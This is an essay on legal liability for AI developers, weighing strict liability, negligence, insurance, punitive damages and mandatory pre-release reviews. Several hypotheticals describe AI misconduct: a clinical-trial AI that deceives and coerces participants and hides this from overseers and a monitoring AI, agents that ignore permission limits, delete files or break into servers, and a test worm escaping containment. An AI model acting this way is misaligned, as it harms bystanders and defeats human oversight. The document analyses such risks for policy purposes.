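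The second reading would penalise developers for adding safeguards. An airbag that inflates in exactly the impacts its maker specified has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. AI developers, by contrast, tend to state safety goals as results, such as blocking harmful content. Whenever a filter lets something harmful through, the system has departed from what its developer intended, so the developer would be strictly liable no matter how good the filter was. A developer that never added a filter would have set no such standard and so could not be liable for failing to meet it.

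The main argument for reviving section 402A for software and other intangible products rests on reading the section as a kind of warranty imposed by law, rather than mainly a rule about factory flaws. Under that warranty, a product should not be more dangerous than consumers expect. The victim needed no contract with the manufacturer, and a disclaimer could not cancel the protection. Users who have been adequately warned do not expect a filter to be perfect, so a single failure would not make it defective, but a chatbot that encouraged a child to kill himself would still be defective.

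This approach would be a good way to avoid penalizing developers for using safeguards, but its reach would depend heavily on the warning. Developers already tell users that chatbots make mistakes. If that is enough to lower what consumers can expect, the strict rule would rarely cover an ordinary error. Bystanders never see the warning, so they would need a different standard, such as what the public is entitled to expect.

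### Ramakrishnan's case against general strict liability

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits AI because models are so versatile. The same model can teach, diagnose, write code and act as an agent, while the stricter rules developed around particular activities. A general duty to take reasonable care can apply to all of a model's uses.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. The theft would not have happened without the model, so a fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay. In another example, a university receives a copy of a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is harmed, the university may deserve to pay, but it is hard to see why the developer should when it had no reason to expect carelessness.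 A model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot foresee them all or easily insure against them.

A control test would not make the developer strictly liable in the university example, because the developer has no power over the university's copy. The programming tutor is a harder case. A developer that hosts the tutor could have reduced such thefts by making it refuse to teach certain skills, so the developer's control may be significant. The developer would escape strict liability only because teaching people to program is not especially risky. The argument from misuse is therefore strongest against rules that ignore control.

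The other main argument is that developers do not capture all the benefits they provide. Suppose a million people ask a free chatbot about the safe dose of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $20 to the person who asks and earns the developer ten cents. One person uses the information for self-harm, causing a $5 million loss. The answers are worth $20 million, but the developer earns only $100,000. If strict liability makes it pay for the loss, it will refuse to answer. Under a negligence rule, it can answer without being liable, provided that answering is reasonable and it takes sensible precautions for users who seem to be in distress.

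A supporter of strict liability could say that the developer should charge for its service, since $5 from each user would cover the loss and still leave each of them $15 better off. But that works only when the people who benefit are customers and willing to pay. When a model finds a flaw in software that millions of people use, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't the developer's customers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, which also protect people who don't buy them. Liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market.

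Control does not remove this problem and may make it worse. A developer that hosts its model can respond to strict liability by quickly making the model refuse a whole class of questions, which makes it less useful. An open-weight developer cannot do this after release, but it can choose not to release the model at all.

### What product liability leaves out

Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for a small class of flagrant malfunctions but doubts that it could replace negligence, because product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed commercially. If thieves steal a badly guarded model and use it to kill people, the developer has not sold or commercially distributed it. The same is true if the developer lends a copy to an outside tester without noticing that the tester employs a criminal. An open-weight release might not qualify either if the developer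 had no commercial motive. Negligence could apply in each of these cases, even if the developer had lost control of the model by the time of the harm.

Another objection is that the defect tests focus a jury on the finished product, when the complaint may be about how people behaved. For example, a developer's staff might review suspicious activity and miss an obvious cyberattack. No alternative design of the model would have helped. If a separate monitoring model missed the attack instead, the court might have to decide whether that model was part of the product the developer sold. In a negligence case, the court could just ask whether the developer had monitored its systems with reasonable care.

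Legislatures can fix some of this. The U.S. Senate bill includes testing and auditing in its definition of design, and the Future of Life Institute bill lists monitoring and incident response among the factors relevant to a defect. But the more a defect test examines what the company's staff did, the more it resembles a negligence test.

### Treating the model as an employee

Under vicarious liability, a developer would pay damages whenever its model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, so courts would not have to decide whether the model is a product. Ramakrishnan sees little conceptual difficulty when the act resembles an intentional wrong, such as fraud. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, takes a similar approach.

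Careless mistakes are harder to judge, because a court would need a standard for a reasonably careful model. It could compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but if almost every doctor uses the same model, they all make the same errors, and the comparison can't show whether the model was careful enough. A model that runs a smart home and accidentally burns it down has no obvious human counterpart.

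The rule could also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer can either train its model to refuse dangerous requests from people who seem malicious or check users' identities before giving them access to a more capable version. If the developer is liable only when the model behaves carelessly, it has a reason to choose the training even when identity checks would prevent more harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, without considering the model's conduct.

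Vicarious liability also depends on a continuing relationship. Once a stranger downloads and runs a model, it no longer acts on the developer's behalf, so the developer can't be sued as its employer. Even a hosted agent can act outside the scope of its task, as when a user sends it to buy party supplies and it defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation.

The main advantage of Ramakrishnan's proposal is that it would cover losses that negligence law now leaves out. If a carelessly tested sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer generally owes nothing under existing negligence law, because the customer has lost only money. Ramakrishnan would close this gap by recognising a new duty to take care not to release agents that commit what would be serious wrongs if a human committed them. New York's highest court has done something similar for human employees, allowing victims of a bank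 employee's fraud to sue the bank for careless supervision. The new duty might also cover an agent that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it but forces the company to pay for an investigation.

### Proving carelessness from outside the company

The best-known objection to a negligence rule is that victims cannot see what the company did. Ramakrishnan answers with the malfunction rule, which would let a victim reach a jury without further proof when a model's behaviour resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or when a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself. A stronger version would make the developer prove it had been careful.

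The idea extends the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). One version requires that the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the accident. Ramakrishnan finds this version of little use for AI because control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones. That seems right, since a developer has the same control over its hosted model whether it tested the model for a year or a weekend. Control shows who could have acted, but a court would need other evidence to decide whether they acted badly.

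Victims would also have trouble finding experts. Many independent specialists once worked for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and testing organisations depend on developers for access. A malfunction rule would let some victims do without such experts.

Early lawsuits suggest that victims can sometimes find out a good deal about a developer's conduct. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release a model before Google's. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence cases tend to reveal more of this information than strict liability cases would, because plaintiffs have to look for it. This benefits the public, but the plaintiffs bear the cost of finding the information.

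A victim who proves that testing was careless must also show that better testing would have prevented the harm. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace a harmful answer through a model's billions of numbers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In the federal case *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court can infer that the carelessness caused it.

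These changes would help most after a flagrant failure. They would do much less for a patient who receives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and supporters of strict liability have their best reply in this case. Nothing about the answer suggests carelessness, and any evidence of it is on the developer's computers. This reply is much weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer never sees the conversation and the hospital running the model may hold all the logs. The developer would still hold the evidence of what it knew before release.

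### When nobody agrees what careful means

Choi favours negligence for a different reason. Rules about dangerous technology or defective products let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause, whereas negligence focuses on the people who design, test and maintain a system. Even if no one could have foreseen a model's behaviour in detail, its developer may have been careless to release such an unpredictable system without proper controls.

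But a court needs an idea of what careful people do before it can find someone careless. Choi acknowledges that experts have never agreed on what makes ordinary software development reasonable, and that, according to the US government's AI risk framework, there is a lack of consensus on how to measure risk. One solution is to treat developers like doctors, who are generally not liable if they follow an established practice, even one that most of their colleagues reject. Developers would have to testify about what the industry does, and courts could still condemn practices that are obviously unacceptable.

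This standard is weak because an entire industry can be careless. If every developer tests agents for a week before release, a week becomes the custom. Ordinary negligence avoids this problem because a court can find that the whole industry has fallen short, but the court must then decide for itself how much testing is enough. Under strict liability, the court does not have to make that decision, which is the strongest reply to Choi. The reply is no weaker when the developer has little control, because there is probably even less agreement about when it is reasonable to publish a powerful model's weights than about how to run a hosted one.

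Choi counters that strict liability is supposed to make the party with the best information use it, so if developers do not know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, making them pay for it only penalizes them. The penalty may lead them to release less, which Choi accepts as a good reason for strict liability if AI is not ready for the public. It could also give them a reason to look for better methods, but only if they have some prospect of finding any.

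### Precautions that nobody takes yet

Weil objects that negligence rewards only known precautions. This objection is strongest when scientists cannot yet predict or prevent a dangerous behaviour, because a court then cannot identify a safeguard the developer should have used.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misunderstands negligence, because going ahead with an activity can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. A developer that argued in its defence that it could not prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would be inviting punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which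 an AI developer had tried this defence. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

This is a good answer when a model is plainly too dangerous to release. But most models are useful to many people and, like a drug that helps most patients, are not too harmful for anyone to use. If a popular model has a rare failure that no developer knows how to prevent, a court would seldom find it careless to release the model. Negligence liability also gives a company that already meets the expected standard little reason to invent a better safeguard, except to avoid falling behind if competitors adopt one.

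Weil's point is therefore strongest for hosted models, because a developer that finds a new safeguard after release can add it to every copy. For an open-weight model, strict liability could encourage new precautions only before release.

### Who will decide?

Even Ramakrishnan does not think that negligence is sufficient. Liability of any kind can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and in a 2025 article Ramakrishnan and the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the law should at least make the largest developers disclose important facts about their riskiest work. Ball is more sceptical of tort law and objects that lawsuits would set standards slowly and unpredictably. He has separately proposed that private bodies that the government authorises and oversees should certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their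 customers' misuse of their models.

Ball's proposal would give developers more certainty, but some victims of misuse would have no one to sue except a criminal who may be impossible to find or unable to pay. A certified developer would also have little legal reason to do more about misuse than its certificate required. This weak incentive is a bigger problem for hosted models, which may change many times after certification, than for open-weight models, whose developers make nearly all their safety decisions before release.

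Ryan Calo predicts that courts will probably not go beyond negligence on their own if they consider AI useful, and most rulings so far fit that prediction. *Garcia* went a little further by accepting a product claim, but it was one trial court's decision at an early stage of the case. A broader strict liability rule would more likely come from a legislature, and a bill such as New Jersey's could impose one on chatbot providers regardless of how much control each has.

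## Does strict liability make developers analyse risk before release?

Weil's complaint that negligence rewards only known precautions applies especially to pre-deployment risk analysis, in which a developer studies what harm a model could do, how likely that harm is and what would reduce it. This analysis costs money and may delay a launch. Supporters of strict liability expect a company that must pay for any harm to look for possible harms before release. Economic theory supports this expectation, but only for a developer that can pay and expects to be sued.

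### Precautions that a court can and cannot check

The economist Steven Shavell set out the theory in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident costing h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the total

x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability, the company bears the costs of both precautions and accidents, so it chooses the level of care that minimises their sum. Under negligence, a well-informed court sets the legal standard at that same level. The company meets the standard to avoid liability and has no reason to exceed it, so both rules produce the same level of care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) credits this result to a 1973 article by John Prather Brown.

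Negligence and strict liability create different incentives when a court cannot observe a precaution or work out how much of it is enough. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An otherwise careful driver gains no legal advantage under negligence by checking more often, but under strict liability pays for every accident that a glance would have prevented. The 1980 article applies this reasoning to a firm's research into safety technology. If courts leave such research out of the standard of care, firms will spend too little on it.

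The same reasoning applies to how much of an activity people undertake. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers owe injured pedestrians nothing under negligence, so fares leave out the cost of accidents and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover that cost and demand falls. Under negligence, the price of a hosted agent could likewise leave out the cost of the agent's break-ins to other people's servers. Customers who understood a risk to themselves would treat it as part of the price, but they would not do the same for a risk to strangers.

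A drawback of strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the harm and on each side's care can give both sides the right incentives. Strict liability is better when restraining the injurer matters more than restraining the victim. The case for it is therefore stronger when a stranger's agent deletes a business's records on an ordinary working day than when the victim is a customer who decides how many jobs to give the agent.

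A court can see some of a developer's risk analysis. A jury can find out whether the developer did a review, how long it took and what it recommended. For example, a jury can assess the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into a week.

The depth of a risk review is much harder to judge. Two teams can each spend six weeks and produce a hundred-page report, though only one of them tried seriously to make the model misbehave. Testers decide which attacks to attempt, how long to persist and whether to follow up an odd result. The main evidence that a review was shallow is the tests nobody ran, but every review omits an enormous number of tests. After an accident, one of the omitted tests will look obvious, so a court may condemn even a thorough review.

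### A $200 million example

Suppose a new model has a 4% chance of causing $200 million of harm. A thorough review costs $3 million and leads to fixes that cut the chance to 1%. The table shows what the developer expects to pay in total, assuming it takes all the other precautions a court would look for.

| Situation | Without the review | With the review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | $8 million | $5 million | Review |
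| Negligence, court can judge the review | $8 million | $3 million | Review |
| Negligence, court cannot judge the review | $0 | $3 million | Skip |
| Strict liability, developer can pay only $50 million | $2 million | $3.5 million | Skip |

The review costs $3 million and reduces expected harm by $6 million, so it benefits society. Under strict liability, a solvent developer will pay for it. Under negligence, the developer will also pay for it if the court can tell a deep review from a shallow one. Otherwise, a cheap review with a respectable report protects the developer from liability just as well.

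Real courts fall between these extremes. If a court would detect a sham review 25% of the time, skipping the real one costs the developer $2 million on average, less than the $3 million a real review costs, so the developer skips it. The real review becomes cheaper once the chance of detection passes 37.5%. If courts also wrongly condemned good reviews 20% of the time, a developer that reviewed properly would expect to pay $3.4 million, and the necessary chance of detection would rise to 42.5%. Negligence can therefore give developers a reason to do real reviews even when courts make many mistakes. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would help by catching more sham reviews, but it would also wrongly condemn some real ones.

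Courts' mistakes can even lead companies to take too much care. According to Shavell's 2005 survey, companies may exceed the legal standard to leave a margin for those mistakes. But they have this incentive only if extra care improves their chances in court. If a court can see how long a developer's report is but cannot assess the tests it describes, the developer has reason to lengthen the report rather than improve the tests.

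Strict liability has a weakness too, because victims may never trace the harm to the developer. The review costs $3 million and reduces expected harm by $6 million, so it saves the developer money only if the developer expects to pay for more than half of the harm it causes. That seems likely for a hosted agent that leaves logs in a customer's account, but doubtful for a model that helps a thief steal bank logins from people who never learn that AI was involved.

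A developer will pay for a risk review only if it already has some idea of the danger. If it puts the risk at 1% and thinks a review would cut it to 0.25%, it expects to pay $2 million without the review and $3.5 million with it, so it skips the review. van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies keenest to release models are those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. Strict liability does little to correct a developer that is sincerely overconfident.

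A review can be worth its price even when nobody knows how to fix the problem it finds. Suppose the 4% risk is an average across two kinds of model that look alike until they are reviewed. Nine in ten carry a 1% risk and one in ten carries a 31% risk, and releasing either kind earns $10 million. A strictly liable developer that releases without a review expects to make $2 million after paying for harm. If it spends $3 million on a review that identifies which kind it has, and withholds the dangerous kind, it expects to make $4.2 million. This partly answers Choi's objection that liability merely penalises developers who do not know how to prevent a harm, because those developers can still decide not to release the model.

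### Developers that cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court would award. In the example, a developer with $50 million treats a $200 million disaster as a $50 million one, because it cannot lose more than it has. Strict liability makes the review worthwhile only for a developer with more than $100 million.

Negligence can do better here if the court can judge the review. Under strict liability, a developer with $90 million expects to pay $3.6 million if it skips the review and $3.9 million if it does the review, because it remains liable either way, so it skips the review. Under negligence, the review removes all liability, so the developer compares $3.6 million without the review to $3 million with it, and does the review. The choice of rule for small developers therefore depends on whether the bigger problem is that courts cannot judge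 reviews or that developers cannot pay for the harm they cause.

Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, explain that when the size of the harm is uncertain, a company that might go bankrupt can spend too little or too much on care. It can spend too little because it gains less from avoiding a disaster it could not pay for. But money spent on care also costs it less, since in a bankruptcy that money would have gone to its creditors anyway, and this can lead it to spend too much.

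Companies may also arrange to be judgment-proof. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that in 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two of its former employees. Regulators later discovered that both companies were illegally discharging Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. The firm was worth $32 by then and never paid. An AI developer could try something similar by releasing its riskiest agents through a company with few assets, unless the law also applied to the parent company, as the ARCH Act would.

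### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require a developer to carry $200 million of liability insurance before releasing the model. Leaving aside the insurer's overheads and profit, a fair premium would be $8 million without the review and $2 million with it. Even the developer with $50 million would then choose the review, because its total cost, including the review, would fall from $8 million to $5 million. It would also face the cost before release, when it can still change its plans. Trout argues that this counteracts the winner's curse, because an overconfident developer must pay a premium based on somebody else's estimate.

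This assumes that the insurer can judge the review. If it cannot, it will charge the same premium with or without the review, and the developer will save $3 million by skipping it. Shavell's survey shows that insurers who cannot observe care tend to sell only partial cover, so that the policyholder keeps a stake in avoiding accidents. Partial cover would not be enough here, because a developer left with $50 million at stake would skip the review, just as it did with no insurance.

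Compulsory insurance thus shifts the job of judging developers' risk reviews from courts to insurers. Insurers have some advantages because they can inspect a system before release, refuse cover to a developer that denies them access, and compare one developer with another.

Trout's evidence comes from nuclear power, where insurers employ specialist engineers to inspect plants. One insurer, a mutual owned by the power companies, requires its members to join an industry body that also inspects plants. In one case that body told a company's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout expects AI insurers to be similarly active. They would have too few past disasters to set prices from statistics, so they would have to study how accidents could happen. They would also probably have to pool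 their money, so they would face little competitive pressure to be lenient.

This may not carry over to AI. An engineer can inspect a reactor against an understood design, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, as Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think insurers' influence over their customers is often overstated. They add that insurers may find the largest AI risks impossible to cover because the sums are so uncertain and large.

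Insurers normally want a cap on what they might have to pay, and Trout and Weil disagree about whether the law should give them one. In the example, any cap above $100 million would keep the review worthwhile, so the cap need not equal the whole harm. Trout similarly argues that raising a cap much beyond about $200 billion would probably make developers less active but no more careful. But less activity may be the right response to a very large risk. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public to bear the worst losses, and would instead require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer or its own investors agreed to provide that cover.

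### Punitive damages for near misses

For catastrophes too large to insure, Weil would use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug badly harms 100 participants, at $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. A jury also decides that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

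0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A developer that expected such awards would have reason to test for deception before release, even if it thought there would be few victims.

American courts would resist awarding such punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove against an AI developer. They also dislike punitive awards that greatly exceed the compensation, and here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil acknowledges both barriers but thinks state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine.

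Estimating the risk is a more basic difficulty. If the jury chose 0.02%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and no record of past catastrophes could show which figure was right. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair reply, but an error matters more when a jury is setting damages. A regulator whose estimate is wrong by a factor of ten may still order a sensible safeguard, while the same error by a jury changes the award by $1.8 billion.

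The method also depends on near misses happening and reaching court. If only one in ten such deployments led to a successful lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion of risk, and full deterrence would require an award of $20 billion. Weil accepts that the approach works badly if warning accidents are rare. It could also fail if the cheapest way to avoid small accidents does nothing to prevent large ones. For example, a developer might train its agent never to mislead trial participants without reducing its tendency to deceive its overseers.

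Finally, a developer has to be able to pay the $2 billion. Insurance could help, but Shavell notes that some American jurisdictions do not allow insurance against punitive damages. A legislature there that wanted to use both punitive damages and insurance would have to change that rule, and insurers would then have to price a risk that juries can barely estimate.

### Evidence from other industries

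In 1987, 27 American states held polluters strictly liable for the cost of cleaning up toxic waste sites outside Superfund, the federal clean-up programme. By 1995, 40 did. The other states relied on negligence. This difference created a natural experiment, and Alberini and Austin compared the two groups using chemical spills reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1995.

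Initial comparisons linked strict liability to more spills and more injuries. The 1998 paper found that strict-liability states generally had 30% to 70% more spills than the size of their industries would predict, although for some solvents the difference disappeared after adjustment for the mix of industries. In the 1999 paper, which counted people injured in spills, a simple comparison suggested more than twice as many injuries under strict liability. Adjusting for lasting differences between states reduced the gap to about 40%.

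But states that had suffered many spills and injuries were also more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin accounted for this, the result reversed, and strict liability appeared to reduce injuries. In a separate estimate using only strict-liability states, injuries fell by about 10% over five years. The reversal is believable because they show that past spills predicted which states changed their laws. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since estimates from the same records range from a doubling of injuries to a decline, depending on the statistical method. Federal law already imposed strict liability at the worst sites in every state, so the studies measure only what the state laws added.

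The findings on small firms bear more directly on AI. Under strict liability, states with more small plants (fewer than 20 employees) had more spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, while the number of larger plants made little difference. Small firms may have ignored damages they could never pay, or large firms may have handed risky work to small ones, as Allied Chemical did. However, small plants' share of all plants rose only from 67% to 70% over the period, which suggests that large firms did not do this on a large scale. Strict liability for AI developers would probably also give small firms too little reason to prevent harm they could not pay for, unless insurance were compulsory.

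*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) shows how liability affects customers. In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. The study used a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003 to examine what happened when a plane passed that age. Its maker could do almost nothing about the safety of a plane it had built 18 years earlier, so any change had to come mainly from owners and pilots, who could no longer sue the maker.

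Accidents became about 13.6% less likely, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok's summary of the published version. Owners retired older planes and flew less at night, and pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. The accidents pilots can do most to prevent, those that did not involve mechanical failure, fell markedly.

This finding is a reason for caution about making AI developers pay for all losses, because a clinic that expects them to do so may be careless about which permissions it gives an agent. Reducing a careless clinic's compensation would help when the clinic is the victim, but when the victim is a stranger, the clinic needs some liability of its own. The study does not show whether liability made aircraft makers more or less careful, because it was designed to hold their contribution constant. The makers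 had also lost control of the planes, so the closest comparison is with an open-weight model. The developer of a hosted agent can still improve it at any time after release.

Liability can also lead a supplier to drop some customers. In the 1990s some American companies stopped selling polymers and other raw materials to makers of permanent medical implants because they feared lawsuits. Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects these suppliers from most lawsuits over finished implants.

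The developer of a general-purpose model, like a polymer supplier, serves many industries, some much riskier than others. If strictly liable, it might stop serving hospitals rather than study how its model behaves in them. But a polymer supplier knew little about the finished implants made from its material and could not alter them after surgery. The developer of a hosted model can watch for failures in hospitals and correct them, so it can reduce its liability without leaving the market.

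The spill studies and the aircraft study measured spills, injuries, aircraft accidents and flying habits, so they don't directly test whether strict liability makes AI developers analyse risk. A chemical company, for example, can reduce spills by buying better valves without studying its risks any more closely. A direct test would compare how thorough developers' reviews were before and after a state adopted strict liability, preferably with outside experts grading the reviews without knowing which rule applied.

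### Will developers write down what they find?

A thorough analysis normally leaves written records, which victims' lawyers may later obtain. Suppose an engineer writes a memo warning that an agent sometimes ignores its permission limits. The developer releases the agent anyway, and it deletes a company's files. Under negligence, the memo may decide the case because it shows that the developer knew of the danger. Without it, the company would need experts to prove that the developer should have known.

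Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence liability could discourage developers from investigating or documenting risks. The effect is strongest when a developer suspects a flaw that would be expensive to fix, since a written finding would force it to either pay for the fix or accept a weak position in court. But a careful developer also needs records to prove that it was careful. Developers therefore have a reason to document their precautions and keep their doubts out of writing, so a safety report may omit serious concerns that engineers discuss only in person.

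Strict liability should discourage candid records less than negligence does. The developer owes compensation for the deleted files whether or not the memo exists, so it may as well put the warning in writing, where someone might act on it. This is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain risks. They also mention keeping negligence but reducing the problem by requiring developers to document risks or by letting courts treat the documents as evidence of care.

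Under strict liability, developers would still have some reasons not to record the risks they find. A victim must prove that the model caused the harm, and a memo describing the same failure would help prove this. A developer's own analysis might also help the victim show that the risk was foreseeable and highly significant, as section 20 requires.

The punitive damages Weil proposes for catastrophes too large to compensate would make the problem worse. If a developer's files contained an estimate that its clinical-trial system had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the jury would naturally start from that number when setting damages. A developer that could owe $2 billion because of such an estimate has a strong reason never to make one. Punitive damages could therefore discourage the risk analysis that strict liability is supposed to encourage.

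*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes another approach: proposals to grant immunity from lawsuits to companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. In principle, an immune company can be frank about its failures. But like a developer certified under Ball's proposal, it would have little legal reason to go beyond what the audit required, so its risk analysis might be well documented but shallow.

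Insurance gives developers a reason to document their risk analysis even under strict liability. In the $200 million example, a developer that could show its insurer a convincing review would save $6 million on its premium. Victims might later obtain the same documents, but these would add little to what the developer already owed under strict liability unless courts used them to calculate punitive damages.

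## Should the law also require review before release?

Even if strict liability gives a developer a good reason to review a model before release, the developer still decides whether to do it. A legislature could instead require the review. Whether people support that requirement may depend on how much they expect the threat of lawsuits to influence developers. The requirement would matter most where liability is a weak incentive, such as when a developer cannot pay damages, expects victims never to trace the harm, or is overconfident about its model.

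### What an adequate review contains

A law that required only "a risk assessment" might produce long reports that do little more than reassure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, is more specific and would require large developers to publish how they test for dangerous abilities, involve outsiders, secure their models and decide on release. The bill covers only catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, but much the same steps would suit smaller risks.

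Suppose a developer plans to release a hosted agent that books appointments for clinics. The review would begin by listing hazards, including those to people who are not customers. The agent might break into another clinic's system to find an earlier slot, or email a file to the wrong patient. A dishonest receptionist might use it to steal a rival's patient list.

Testers would then find out whether the agent can do these things, how often it does them unprompted, and how easily a user can make it do them. Rare failures are hard to rule out. If the agent never breaks in during 1,000 test jobs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because

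(1 − 0.003)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.05.

At a million jobs a month, that could mean almost 3,000 break-ins. Lowering that upper limit to ten would take about 300,000 test jobs without a break-in, and the tests would still have to resemble real work. The review of a hosted agent should therefore also state how the developer will watch for failures after release and when it will shut the agent off.

Testing can cause harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who ask a new model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages machines around the world. So somebody has to check the containment plan before testing starts, which may be months before any public release. According to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover containment after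 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The developer also has to decide who can use the agent and what the agent can access. The developer might start with twenty clinics, block access to outside networks and require a person to approve every cancellation. If the developer later relaxes these limits, the original review may no longer apply. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", such as enabling fine-tuning, adding a feature or publishing the weights, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

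An independent reviewer needs access to staff and records, and must not lose money for reporting problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. But the annual audit would check only whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework was good enough.

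Finally, the developer has to decide whether to release the agent or wait, and record who decided and on what evidence. Before it sees the results, it should set the failure rate it will tolerate, since it may be tempted to accept any result when a launch is close. It needs to decide separately whether to deploy the agent internally, because an agent that is not ready for customers may already be running on the company's servers.

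### Shavell's criteria

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell gave four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, as a developer that hosts its model usually does. But officials who receive incident reports from every developer may notice that three companies' agents are failing in the same way, which none of the three could see alone. Officials also need less knowledge to require review than to prescribe safeguards, because a review requirement leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

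The case for regulation is stronger when a developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. No developer could pay for a million deaths, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. A developer's control over its model doesn't change this, since even a developer that could stop every copy within a second can lose only its own assets.

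Control has more effect on a developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit, because the logs of a hosted agent can link the agent to a break-in. But logs help only victims who suspect that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point to harms, such as election interference, that seldom give any particular person a tort claim.

Strict liability generally costs less to run than a review requirement, because courts spend money only after somebody claims to have been harmed, while a duty to review costs money at every release. If six developers each made ten major changes a year and each review cost $3 million, the reviews would cost $180 million a year, plus whatever the government spent on inspectors. The requirement would add less to costs if strict liability already led developers to do most of these reviews. A legislature could reduce the added cost further by limiting the duty to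 the largest companies and the riskiest changes.

For a developer that controls its system, the criteria therefore support liability for harms that victims can trace and the developer can pay for, such as an agent's break-in at a clinic. For catastrophes and harms that victims cannot trace, they support a duty to review before release. Shavell expected many activities to need both.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

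Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to. They want tort law to fill the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI properly, and to play a supporting role afterwards. One of their reasons is that tort law is slow. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle first, so developers would have few rulings from which to learn what the law requires.

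They think tort law is still useful once regulation exists. Regulations go out of date, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency. The threat of damages also adds to the cost of breaking a rule, which helps when violations are hard for inspectors to detect.

Weil thinks tort law should be central. Weil sees the basic problem as developers creating risks for other people without paying for them, and liability makes them pay. Regulators know less about frontier models than developers do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. A developer that expects to pay for harm will probably adopt any practice that is clearly worth its cost, even if no rule requires it. Because courts are slow, Weil wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance.

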